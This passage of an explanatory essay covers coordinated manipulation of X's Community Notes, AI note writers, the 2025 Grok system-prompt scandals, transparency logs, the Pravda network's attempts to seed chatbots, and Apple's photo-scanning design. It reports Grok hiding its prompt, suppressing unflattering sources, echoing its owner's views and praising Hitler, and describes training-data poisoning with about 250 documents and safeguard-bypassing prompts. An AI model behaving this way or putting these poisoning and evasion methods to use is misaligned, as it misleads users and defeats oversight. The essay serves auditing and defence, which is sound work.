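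Fewer than ten ratings were enough to lift 7.0% of the notes that scored below the median over the threshold. The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes accounts with more extreme positions than the simulated ones reached. Among all notes below the threshold, the share was 27% to 32%, but that includes many notes that had nearly qualified already. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could be lifted over the threshold with so few ratings. The paper estimates that moving one susceptible note costs about $30, nearly all of it for keeping ten accounts.

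They also found a scoring flaw that, in rare cases, lets a "not helpful" rating raise a note's score. If almost all the raters are on one side, a harsh rating from someone further out on that side tilts the fitted line and raises its height at the centre.

The designers reply that the study's attack targeted only the core calculation, which X surrounds with safeguards. X looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes together, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. The last safeguard does little against this attack, which is designed to supply friendly raters on both sides. X has therefore added another check. It asks some contributors to rate particular notes, recalculates the score from those solicited ratings alone, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. If X drew 1% of contributors for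 a note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts to get enough of them into the sample.

This seems a good defense against a small group that picks its targets, though the success rates above are for the system without it. The designers concede that open data lets attackers prepare with almost no effort, and say they could not change this without giving up transparency. Raising the threshold or the minimum number of ratings would make attacks harder, but would also delay good notes.

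Truong and colleagues, at Indiana University, studied how raters could instead keep good notes off the site. They generated 1.8 million artificial ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters, matched the mix of ratings to the real data, and ran X's code on them. Because they had assigned each note its true helpfulness, they could count the software's mistakes. When about 20% of raters marked down only one side's helpful notes, the software published none of those notes and published the other side's notes as before. In a polarised population, 5% of raters were enough to suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes. The software filters out raters who often disagree with the final outcome, but a large enough group of bad raters changes the outcome and so avoids being removed.

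Five per cent of 1.15 million raters is nearly 58,000 people. The simulation scattered its saboteurs at random over the notes, whereas a real group would concentrate on the few that mattered to it and could be far smaller. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes a group of five accounts. During the 2024 UK election, they rated down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others in his party. An unusually high proportion of those notes lost their "helpful" status. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and X did not answer its questions.

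Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* reports that a Telegram channel openly asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate down a note that X was already showing. About a day later, X was no longer showing it. The Review found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The Federalist's *Block Community Notes We Don't Like* (2024) accused volunteers for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign of planning to block notes, based on messages from a chat server. None of these cases proves that organized rating caused a note to disappear, because notes also disappear when ordinary raters disagree.

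### Notes that never appear

Blocking a note is easier than promoting one, because promotion needs support from both sides and one side's refusal is usually enough to prevent it. That refusal doesn't have to be coordinated. In June 2026 a claim spread on X that a late update in the Los Angeles mayoral count had added 24,000 votes and that Spencer Pratt, the conservative candidate, had received none of them. The Associated Press's automated feed had loaded the candidates in two steps, sixty seconds apart, and someone had taken a screenshot in between. Pratt had received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

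In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Together, the posts had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results, but X displayed none of them. Nearly all had plenty of ratings, but the raters had not agreed. DiResta, who supports Community Notes as a complement to fact-checking, concludes that a committed faction can block notes that state an established fact.

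The calculation worked as published here, and a rerun would have confirmed that. It measures whether opponents agree that a note is helpful, as its designers intended. When they agree, the notes seem to be reliable. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate. But that figure leaves out the accurate notes that X never showed. Truong and colleagues cite an estimate that 74% of misleading posts for which someone had proposed an accurate note never displayed one.

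Volunteers had written 1.85 million notes by January 2025. X was showing 7.9% of them and had rejected 4.0%. The rest were waiting for more ratings or for raters to agree. Poynter (2024) reported that X showed under 6% of some 15,000 notes written in the three days before the 2024 US election.

Notes that do appear tend to come late. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a post and its note. In a sample of widely shared falsehoods about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, ISD found that 10% received a visible note, after 46 hours on average.

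The delay matters because notes work well once they are up. One study that Miller and colleagues cite found 46% fewer reposts after X attached a note, and another found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the people who posted them would delete them. The largest recent study followed 237,180 posts and their reposts. It also found that notes reduce spread but often arrive after a post's most viral stage, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026).

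### AI note writers

X has responded to the shortage and the delay mainly by letting AI write notes. It admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Anyone may build an AI writer, but it must submit 50 trial notes before X admits it. At least 95% of the notes need working links, and at least 98% must pass an abuse classifier. Another model estimates whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion.

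After that, the quota depends on the writer's hit rate, which is the number of notes X shows minus the number it rejects, divided by the number of notes that count towards the rate. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Contributors still rate every note, and the same software calculates the score.

AI took over a large part of the work within months. By X's count, the number of notes it shows per day has risen by 86% since just before the launch. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* (2026) calculated from the public data that eight AI accounts had written 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The largest writer belongs to X, although Indicator described the people behind the bots as a few hobbyists and researchers. Miller and colleagues report that X's Community Writer, which operates several accounts,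 wrote 41% of the notes proposed in four weeks of June and 52% of those that X showed. It uses the same public interface as other AI writers and must meet the same quotas.

The AI notes mostly add to the human ones. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had only AI notes proposed, and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues attribute the first figure to people seeing the AI note and feeling no need to write another. Other possible explanations are that nobody would have written about those posts anyway, or that human writers are giving up. The paper's measurements don't distinguish between these explanations. Keith Coleman, who runs the product at X, told Indicator that the growing number of visible AI notes shows that people clearly value them.

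Outside tests found more modest results. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a field trial in which 13.07% of an AI writer's notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18.02% of human notes. Li and Bakker warn that their writer had to submit later and so collected fewer ratings, which lowers the score. Even so, it had a higher success rate than 84.7% of individual human writers. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes an AI writer for election rumours, whose builder found that raters did not always approve accurate, neutrally worded corrections.

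X trained one of the Community Writer's two drafting models on what raters had found helpful, and uses another model to discard drafts that raters would probably reject. Miller and colleagues evaluated the writer by approval, speed and the number of ratings it uses up, but did not check whether its notes were true. A system trained this way may learn to avoid claims that divide raters, such as the vote count in Los Angeles. X has published the writer's code and prompts, but versions of Grok write the drafts, and outsiders cannot find out why Grok picked one source over another by rerunning the ratings.

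Since February 2026, X has also offered collaborative notes, which AI drafts on request and contributors improve (Social Media Today, *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes*). On a post with 2.9 million views about the Los Angeles count, the tool checked the screenshot instead of the claim. It wrote, citing NBC News and Wikipedia, that the results showed a batch in which Pratt had received no additional votes. Later versions of the note had the facts right. Raters did not agree on the mistaken version either, so X never showed it.

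## Grok's altered instructions: changes made from inside the company

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. Users tag Grok under a post to ask whether something is true, and it replies publicly. Its replies depend partly on its system prompt, and in 2025 changes to its instructions caused three scandals. xAI blamed the first two on unauthorised changes and the third on a faulty update, but outsiders have little evidence for this beyond the company's own statements.

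### February: sources to ignore

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. When users asked who spread the most misinformation on X, it named Musk and Donald Trump. Within days the answer changed. Users who opened the reasoning that Grok displays alongside an answer found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A user called Wyatt Walls posted screenshots, as VentureBeat reported in *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. The reporters behind TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reproduced the behaviour once, but by the morning of Sunday 23 February Grok was naming Trump again. The start time is unknown. Since the model was so new, the instruction can hardly have lasted more than a few days.

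Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed a former OpenAI employee for changing the prompt without asking anyone, and said Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that "the system is working as it should", because users had been able to see the prompt and object. He had a point, but at this stage users mostly saw the prompt by getting Grok to reveal it. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the prompt told Grok never to display it. It also reports that reviewers missed the change before a larger update went live, so a colleague may have had the chance to stop it.

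In April, The Decoder found that Grok had again stopped naming either man, however the question was phrased. Both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now answered that the biggest source was hard to identify. The Decoder took this consistency as a sign of a deliberate change, but its only evidence was Grok's answers.

### May: "white genocide"

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies on X. The episode lasted several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. During that time Grok answered questions about baseball, taxes and a streaming service with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk has promoted.

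Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about the same subject. She told the Associated Press (carried in Newsday, 2025) that someone had evidently hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. She also thought that person had made a mistake that caused the response to appear far more often than intended. If she is right, users caught the change because of that mistake. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have run unnoticed for months.

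xAI explained itself late on 15 May, nearly two days after the change. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the statement, which describes an "unauthorized modification" that circumvented the company's review process and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI named nobody and did not release the wording. Outsiders therefore know to within minutes when the change happened, but not what it was.

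The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

### July: instructions that nobody had published

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added two lines to Grok's published prompt. They instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*, 2025). Users soon complained that Grok had tilted to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, 2025). On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in public replies and called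 itself "MechaHitler".

The published lines seemed the obvious cause. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that making a chatbot more politically incorrect produces a flood of politically incorrect posts. But xAI gave a different account later that week, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said that an update to other code that feeds the bot had brought back a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. They were live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot at about 3 p.m. the next day.

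Its engineers then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the behaviour. They blamed three lines. One described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok responded to hateful threads with more hateful posts.

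The developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Less than two months after xAI promised that the public could review every change, its bot ran for 16 hours on text the public had never seen. The monitoring did not work well either, since xAI's timeline says its staff noticed the bad replies in the morning, at least three hours before the shutdown.

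Nobody outside xAI can repeat the ablations or work out how much the published lines contributed. Musk offered other explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users. Three days later he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025).

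### What a published prompt leaves out

When users asked Grok 4, which xAI launched on 9 July, for its opinion on a topic, it sometimes searched for Musk's. A reader of its prompt could not have predicted this. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that because xAI had built it, it should look up what xAI or Musk had said. In that explanation, xAI does not mention any instruction to consult Musk. The model had apparently learned this reasoning in training, and its search tool let it act on the conclusion.

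xAI corrected the habit through the prompt and published the correction. The new line told Grok that its responses must come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another problem was that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later extended the instruction to cover cases where the user asks it to search, as Willison notes. Here publication worked as promised, because anyone could read what xAI had changed and judge whether it was a sensible fix. It still gave no information about what else the model had learned.

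Outsiders can try to check a published prompt by asking the chatbot to recite its instructions, but the answer is weak evidence. One user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, refused to show its prompt. Willison later added that a display fault might explain the refusal. When another user got Heavy to produce a prompt, Willison noted that it might have searched the web and returned the ordinary Grok 4's prompt.

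He also urged xAI to make the public copy update automatically, since the company was updating it by hand. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that, of eight leading developers, only xAI and Anthropic published their chatbots' system prompts. Anthropic logs its changes too, but leaves out the descriptions of the tools its model can use. xAI's public copy has since gone out of date. A listing of the company's GitHub repositories from September 2026 shows that Grok's prompts were last updated on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated X's feed code and its own coding agent that month in 2026.

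The prompts in use have very likely changed since November. The date alone doesn't prove this, but *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection of prompts that outsiders have extracted from chatbots, includes instructions for Grok 4.2, a newer model. In March 2026, X was investigating Grok again over racist posts, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). Anyone who wanted to compare those posts with Grok's instructions had a public copy that was more than three months old.

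### Two signatures for every change

To make such changes hard to slip in, a company could start with digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given text, and that anyone can check with a matching public key. An engineer who wants to change the prompt signs the new text, and a colleague reads it and signs it too. The server loads only prompts with valid signatures from two different people.

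This is stricter than a rule that staff must ask for review, because the software enforces it. The employee in February would have needed a willing colleague. Whoever made the change in May would have needed one too, or would have had to disable the check on the server. The check would slow changes in an emergency, but the server could let one person restore a version that two people had already approved. xAI dealt with the February instruction by restoring an earlier version.

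The July episode shows that the signatures have to cover all the standing text that reaches the model. If they cover only the prompt file, other code can still add old instructions to the file after two honest engineers have approved it.

Signatures don't constrain management, and the public still has to rely on the company's account of who signed what. To let the public check that account, the company would need a record that it cannot secretly change.

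### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public list that the operator can add to but cannot otherwise change without being noticed. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose false website certificates. For a chatbot, each entry would contain the text of a prompt, the time of the change and the two signatures. If xAI feared that the text would help people evade its safeguards, the entry could contain a cryptographic commitment to the text instead. Outsiders would then see that someone had changed the prompt at 3:15 a.m., and a court could later demand the wording.

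The log arranges the entries in a tree of hashes. With eight entries it looks like this:

```
                  root
             /            \
        h1234              h5678
        /   \              /   \
     h12     h34        h56     h78
     / \     / \        / \     / \
   h1   h2 h3   h4    h5   h6 h7   h8
```

1. The software hashes each entry, which gives h1 to h8.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so h12 = hash(h1 + h2).
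3. It repeats this until a single hash remains, the root.
4. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and publishes both.

If someone later alters one comma in entry 3, h3 changes, and so do h34, h1234 and the root. The altered log no longer matches the root the operator signed.

An **inclusion proof** lets a journalist who has the text of entry 3 check whether it is in the log without needing the other seven entries. She computes its hash, h3, and the operator sends her h4, h12 and h5678. She hashes h3 with h4 to get h34, h12 with h34 to get h1234, and finally h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the published root, the entry is in the log, because nobody can feasibly find a different text that leads to the same root.

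A proof for a log of eight entries needs three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds only one more. A log with 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) entries needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof is 640 bytes.

The journalist can also use a consistency proof to check whether the operator has rewritten old entries. Suppose she saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends her h1234, h56 and h78. She recomputes the old root from the first two. Then she hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h1234 with h5678 to get the new root. If both roots match, the operator has added entries without changing the first six. This proof also stays short as the log grows.

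### Why the log needs witnesses

An operator can still cheat by keeping two logs. For example, xAI's servers could use a log that includes the change of 14 May, while journalists and regulators get another log that omits it. Each log would have its own root, and all inclusion and consistency proofs within each log would be valid. A journalist would find nothing wrong unless she compared her root with one from the other log.

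Witnesses make that comparison a routine step. A witness is an independent organisation, perhaps a university, a newspaper or a rival company, that remembers the last root it saw. When the operator publishes a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the new log extends the old one. It never signs two different roots for logs with the same number of entries.

Suppose there are five witnesses, and everyone who checks the log accepts a root only if at least four of them have signed it. Any two groups of four share at least three members, so xAI could get two conflicting logs accepted only if at least three witnesses broke the rules. If a root needed only three signatures, one corrupt witness could be enough, since two groups of three may share only one member. The witnesses should also be in different countries, so that no government can give orders to three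 of them.

Witnesses check only that everyone sees the same log. Somebody still has to read the entries, and the lines xAI added over the weekend of 4 July would have passed every check described here, since the company approved and published them. The log also has to be tied to the running software, through attestation of the kind Apple uses for its Private Cloud Compute servers, or a server could load a prompt that nobody had logged. Logging a hash of the model's weights as well would reveal when the operator had swapped the model, but not that the new model had learned to look up Musk's opinions.

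In all three episodes, the first warning came from strange answers that users could see and share. X can also use labels from Grok to filter posts from its feed. Altering the instructions for those labels would produce no such answers, so a log might be the only way for outsiders to learn of the change.

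## The Pravda network: steering chatbots through the sources they read

Whoever altered Grok's instructions had access to xAI's systems. An outside campaign has to influence a chatbot through the sources it reads, much as coordinated raters influence Community Notes through their ratings. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish enormous quantities of pro-Russian material but have almost no human readers.

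### Millions of articles, few readers

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. A year later, the network had about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The AI Incident Database (2025), a public archive of AI failures, has the full text of the audit.

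The sites only copy and translate material from Russian state media, officials and Telegram channels. Katharina Bews of the German broadcaster NDR found more than 800,000 articles spanning three years on the German site, and 80% of its sources were Telegram channels, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*.

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Yet one of its English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, and its 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The nonprofit concluded that the intended readers were probably machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

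The evidence of intent is indirect. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor, describe a plan for about 200,000 web pages in Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms (Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises Bloomberg's reporting). Both show that some Russian propagandists aim to influence AI, but neither comes from TigerWeb. The tiny readership can also be explained without that aim, because automated copying is cheap and Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, as *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) notes.

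### Training data and live search

A false article can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. A developer may include it among the billions of pages used to train a model. The effect then takes months to appear and persists after the page is gone, and the answer doesn't link to the article. The chatbot's software may also find the article in a live search and pass it to the model to summarise. This can happen within hours, and the answer may link to the article.

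Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes creating a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, the chatbots probably found the page through live search, since companies don't retrain their models overnight.

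The best evidence for the training route concerns China. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a public training dataset and matched 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, 1.64% of the total, to media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. They then trained an open model, Llama-2-13b, on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English, though that alone can't establish the cause. Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media at higher rates than the models in the paper did.

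A much smaller amount of text can affect a model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough, and that this number barely changed as the models and their datasets grew. The Decoder puts 250 documents at 0.00016% of the training data.

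The behaviour they planted was narrow and harmless, with the model producing gibberish when a particular trigger appeared. Centrum.cz goes well beyond this result when it reports that the study shows 250 documents are enough to get information into a model. Little else in the training data affects how a model responds to an artificial trigger, whereas a false claim about Ukraine's president has to compete with everything else written about him.

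Pravda articles could enter training data through respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited Pravda articles. None of these studies shows that the network has changed a model through training. Most of the evidence about its effects concerns chatbots with live search.

### From 5% to 70%

Tests of how often chatbots repeat such claims have produced very different figures. At least three tests from 2026 add to the NewsGuard audit and the academic study by Alyukov and colleagues. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment run with NewsGuard. Carl Miller's *AI Manipulation* (2026) summarises a study in which the British think tank Demos examined the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian influence operation. GDI's *Russia benefitting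 from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tests chatbots on topics chosen because mainstream outlets had barely covered them.

| Test | Questions | Answers | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 claims the Pravda network had spread, each in innocent, leading and malign form | 450 from 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 5 adapted from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure details from Pravda stories | 416 from 4 chatbots | Confirming the claim | 5% |
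| Miller | Claims made by the Foundation | 3,000 from 5 models | Serving the operation's aim | 16.6% |
| NPR | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims, each in neutral and leading form | 180 from 6 chatbots | Failing to debunk the claim clearly | About 25% |
| GDI | Contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 from 2 models | Repeating the claim, with or without a rebuttal | 70–71% |

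The choice of questions explains much of the spread. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a propagandist who wants the chatbot to write disinformation, and some included instructions for getting around its safeguards. A chatbot could comply with such a prompt without having read any Pravda articles. In a made-up example, if a chatbot repeated false claims in 10% of its answers to innocent questions, 25% to leading ones and 65% to malign ones, NewsGuard's mix would give a rate of 33%, but someone asking innocent questions would get a false answer only 10% of the time.

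How often chatbots cite Pravda sites also depends on the topic. Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots each of 13 questions four times from each of two cities, for 32 answers per question. None of the 96 answers to the three questions on widely debunked claims cited a Pravda site. The five NewsGuard questions produced 14 citations in 160 answers, and the five obscure questions produced 20 in 160. The researchers attribute this to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists.

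But the choice of questions can't fully explain the gap. Alyukov and colleagues counted only 21 answers that supported a false claim. Even if all 21 had come from the five NewsGuard questions, the rate for those questions would have been 13%, well below NewsGuard's 33.6%. NewsGuard also tested six other chatbots and did not publish separate scores, so nobody can compare results for the four chatbots that both studies tested. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim with a warning.

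GDI's results show how much the scoring can matter. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the claims about equally often, but Claude presented them as true in 28% of the answers that repeated them and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

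The experiment by NPR and NewsGuard is the closest to a replication of the 2025 audit, though it used newer claims and no malign prompts. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims. They left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often. Google objected that such questions are rare. That objection applies to all five tests, since none measures how often real users ask about these claims.

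### A gap that a liar can make

Alyukov and colleagues treat data voids as an alternative explanation to grooming. If grooming worked, they argue, Pravda citations would turn up across all kinds of questions, not just obscure ones. This is a reasonable argument against large effects through training, but a weaker one against effects through search, because even a campaign that floods the web on every subject would be visible only where few others have written. They concede that a campaign could target such gaps, but think the network copies too indiscriminately to be doing so.

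An invented event is also, by definition, a data void on the day someone invents it. No reputable outlet had reported the capture of Volnoye, because it had not happened. In Lawfare, Sadeghi accepts that chatbots sometimes pick up falsehoods through such gaps without anyone targeting the chatbots, but maintains that other failures result from deliberate seeding. Both explanations can be true, and in either case a chatbot cannot find a correction until someone publishes one.

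### What a resistant chatbot would need

The software would first have to identify where a claim began. If forty Pravda sites carry one Telegram post, a program that counts pages will count it as forty confirmations. In the Demos study, the answers cited the operation's material through 437 different links, across sites that made one source look like many. Near-identical copies are fairly easy to match, but rewritten ones are harder. Some models already trace claims in their answers, as Claude did with Volnoye, but GDI's repeated questions show that this can be unreliable.

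Most chatbots with web search, including eight of the ten in NewsGuard's audit, show citations, which are useful but incomplete. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. NPR cites a study in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support in the cited sources. A link without a warning can also lend a site credibility. Alyukov and colleagues found 30 answers with a Pravda link that did not support a false claim, and only one of these answers identified the site as a source of disinformation.

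An auditor would therefore need retrieval records listing the searches the software ran, the pages it fetched, the text of each page at that moment and the passages it gave the model. If a false claim appeared in an answer but in none of those passages, the auditor would suspect that it came from the training data or that the model had made it up. Providers could protect users' privacy by releasing records only for questions that auditors had submitted themselves. No provider in these studies appears to offer such records, and GDI had to infer some of Claude's sources from the wording of its answers. EU platform law might eventually require this access for ChatGPT.

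Public tests need fresh questions each time, because publication spoils the old ones. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped generating summaries for them. When a writer for the Australian university UTS (2025) retried two of NewsGuard's prompts, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both claims and linked to fact-checkers. The models may have improved, or the audit may have prompted articles debunking the claims where few had existed. A tester could prove that it hadn't picked the most embarrassing questions afterward by making a cryptographic commitment to its questions before the test. Alyukov and colleagues released everything needed to repeat their study, but outsiders can't rerun NewsGuard's full tests because it draws its claims from a proprietary database.

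For training data, the equivalent of a citation is a record of what the developer used and removed. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) documents how the developers of an open language model removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had done this before. OpenAI says that ChatGPT filters harmful content (InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026)), and Meta told NPR that it filters its training data, but outsiders cannot check such general statements.

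### Who chooses the trusted sources

A provider that decides which sites its chatbot may read is also controlling information. Vladimir Putin, whatever his motives, pointed to this difficulty in 2023 when he complained that Western search engines and AI models were selective and ignored Russian culture. The commentator behind flyingpenguin argues that the criteria Waight and colleagues use for Chinese state media would also apply to American national myths about George Washington. A chatbot that read only approved outlets would also repeat the council's assurance that the dam was sound and never find the woman's photo.

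One reply is that every search engine already ranks its sources, so no option is neutral. This is true but doesn't justify any particular list. A second reply is that independent raters largely agree. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of Russian propaganda in search results, cites a comparison by Lin and colleagues (2023) whose title reports a "high level of correspondence" between ratings of news sites. Such agreement makes it less likely that a list reflects one company's arbitrary choices, though the raters could still share a bias.

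A narrow list of exclusions is easier to defend than a list of approved outlets. It would not exclude the woman's photo, and the owner of each excluded site could demand the evidence against it. TildeOpen's developers relied partly on EU sanctions, which a government decides but are at least public. But exclusions may achieve little. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 of 34 to 1, but the number that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. NewsGuard had warned in 2025 that blocking Pravda's domains would leave the original sources in place, and that the network keeps adding new domains.

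GDI sees no problem with a chatbot citing a state outlet if the answer names the outlet and gives the context. This keeps the material available and lets readers judge it, but it depends on the model adding that context every time and putting it where people will see it. In one Meta AI answer that NPR examined, the first caveat came in the sixth paragraph.

Whichever method a provider chooses, it could publish the list, the reason for each entry and a log of every change. Keeping the list secret does little to stop evasion, because the owner of a blocked site can detect the block by asking the chatbot about an article that appears only on that site.

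## Apple's photo-scanning design: checking a blocklist that cannot be published

A provider can publish a list of blocked websites with little harm, but a list of known child abuse images has to stay secret, because offenders who could read it would learn which of their pictures to alter or replace. Secrecy also makes it easier to hide an entry that doesn't belong, such as the photo of the cracked dam. In August 2021, Apple announced that it would put such a list, in disguised form, on its customers' iPhones and check photos against it before they were uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. It offered several safeguards against governments that might want to add political images. Apple never launched the system, but it published the design in unusual detail.

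In the United States, the blocklist's entries come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which selects the photos, reduces each one to a fingerprint and shares the fingerprints with storage companies in confidence. It doesn't share the photos because the companies cannot legally store them, as Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) explains. A company using the list therefore can't see the photo behind a fingerprint.

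### Fingerprints that survive editing

A list of ordinary hashes would miss any picture resaved at lower quality. Photo blocklists therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay the same, or nearly the same, after small edits.

A simple way to fingerprint a photo is to shrink it to a grid of grey squares and write 1 where a square is brighter than its right-hand neighbour and 0 where it isn't. A row with brightnesses 200, 180, 90 and 120 gives 1, 1, 0. Brightening the whole picture by 10 changes the row to 210, 190, 100 and 130, which still gives 1, 1, 0. Apple's NeuralHash used a neural network trained to give edited copies of a photo the same 96-bit fingerprint.

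Because the fingerprints are designed to match edited copies, they can also produce false matches. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhone software, and others soon produced pairs of unlike images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that its servers would check every match with a second, secret hash. Specter, Wang and colleagues (2023), at Google, instead designed blocklists around cryptographic hashes to make false matches very unlikely, but these hashes miss even trivially edited copies.

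Even a correct match doesn't show why someone has the picture. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) points out that matching generally can't assess context, so the software treats a journalist's or human rights worker's copy like any other.

### Matching against a list that the phone cannot read

Apple's system for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) used private set intersection (PSI). Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes PSI as a way for two parties to find the items their sets have in common without disclosing anything else about the sets. Apple set out the mathematics in *The Apple PSI System*, and small numbers are enough to show the idea.

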